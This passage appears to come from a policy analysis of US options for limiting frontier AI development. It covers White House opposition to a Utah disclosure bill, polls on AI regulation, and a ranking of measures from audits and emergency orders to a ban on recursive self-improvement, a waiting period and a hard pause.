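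A state that tries to regulate frontier AI might face opposition from the White House, as Utah did. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill there requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee with no votes against it. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died there. If the administration fought a disclosure bill from its own party this hard, it would surely fight a waiting period.

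Its influence has limits, though. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments in November, so a letter from the White House will have less influence there. Companies might prefer one federal wait to several state waits with different lengths and definitions, which would give them a reason to support the federal version in Congress.

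### What the public has been asked

Polls show widespread concern, but their wording matters because few people have been asked to choose between these measures.

| Poll | What respondents chose or agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI has been developing "too fast" | 64% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans) |
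| Exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |

Hendrix (2026) reports the Annenberg figures in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The majority among Republicans in that poll is probably the most important figure, because any bill would need Republican votes. But respondents who want more regulation may be thinking of deepfakes or chatbots for children and have no view on how companies train models.

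Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could support a pause, a 90-day wait or just stricter audits. The exit poll is even harder to interpret because it combined AI with data centres. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which could slow the growth of computing a little, but many people object to data centres because of their energy use. A lawmaker can't learn from any of the four results whether voters would accept a delay in new medicines, or a smaller lead over China, in exchange for slower AI progress.

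### Which limits are closest

The table ranks the main options by how soon the United States could adopt them. It leaves out the accord, which companies have already signed, and controls on chips for China, which do not limit American development.

| Measure | Legal authority | Support | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting and audits of AI R&D | New federal or state law | Trahan, Cantwell and outside groups; companies accept audits in general | High: companies already collect some data, but have no common standard |
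| 2. Emergency orders against a dangerous model | New law for development and internal use; export controls already reach access | Members of both parties; Anthropic backs a narrower version | High: detailed text exists |
| 3. Ban on full RSI | New law | Sanders, Casar, Khanna and El-Sayed; Amodei opposes full RSI | Medium: nobody has a reliable test for human control |
| 4. Waiting period | New federal or state law | Amodei, but no leading bill | Medium: needs a capability test and protected usage logs |
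| 5. Hard pause | New law, and a treaty if it is to bind China | Sanders, Casar and Irreplaceable | Low: needs a new regulator, and inspectors if it covers other countries |

The first two measures would hardly slow development in a normal month. They are at the top because Democrats, some Republicans and the largest companies already agree on much of their content. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits have support from both the large developers and safety advocates, and could move quickly.

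Ranking a ban on full RSI above the waiting period is less certain. The ban would be easier to pass because it would barely burden companies now and several lawmakers already want it. The waiting period would be easier to enforce, but it would delay companies' work from the first day. If Anthropic publicly supported a bill with a 60- to 90-day wait, and at least one of its main rivals agreed, the waiting period would rank above the ban. Trahan's audits of RSI would also strengthen the case for the waiting period by giving officials the records they need to check that companies had waited.

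Trump could change the order more than anyone else. If he accepted a brake as part of a larger deal, or could not veto it without losing the annual defence bill, the waiting period could become law in 2027. An incident that killed people or caused billions of dollars of damage might persuade enough Republicans to override his veto. Aroneanu thinks support for unrestricted development will "break dramatically" once it starts to break, though he leads a campaign and has reason to hope so.

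A hard pause would need a larger change than any of these. Another election or a serious accident might persuade Congress to make American companies pause for a few months. To extend the pause for years, lawmakers would probably also need evidence that China had stopped, which no bill in Congress can provide.
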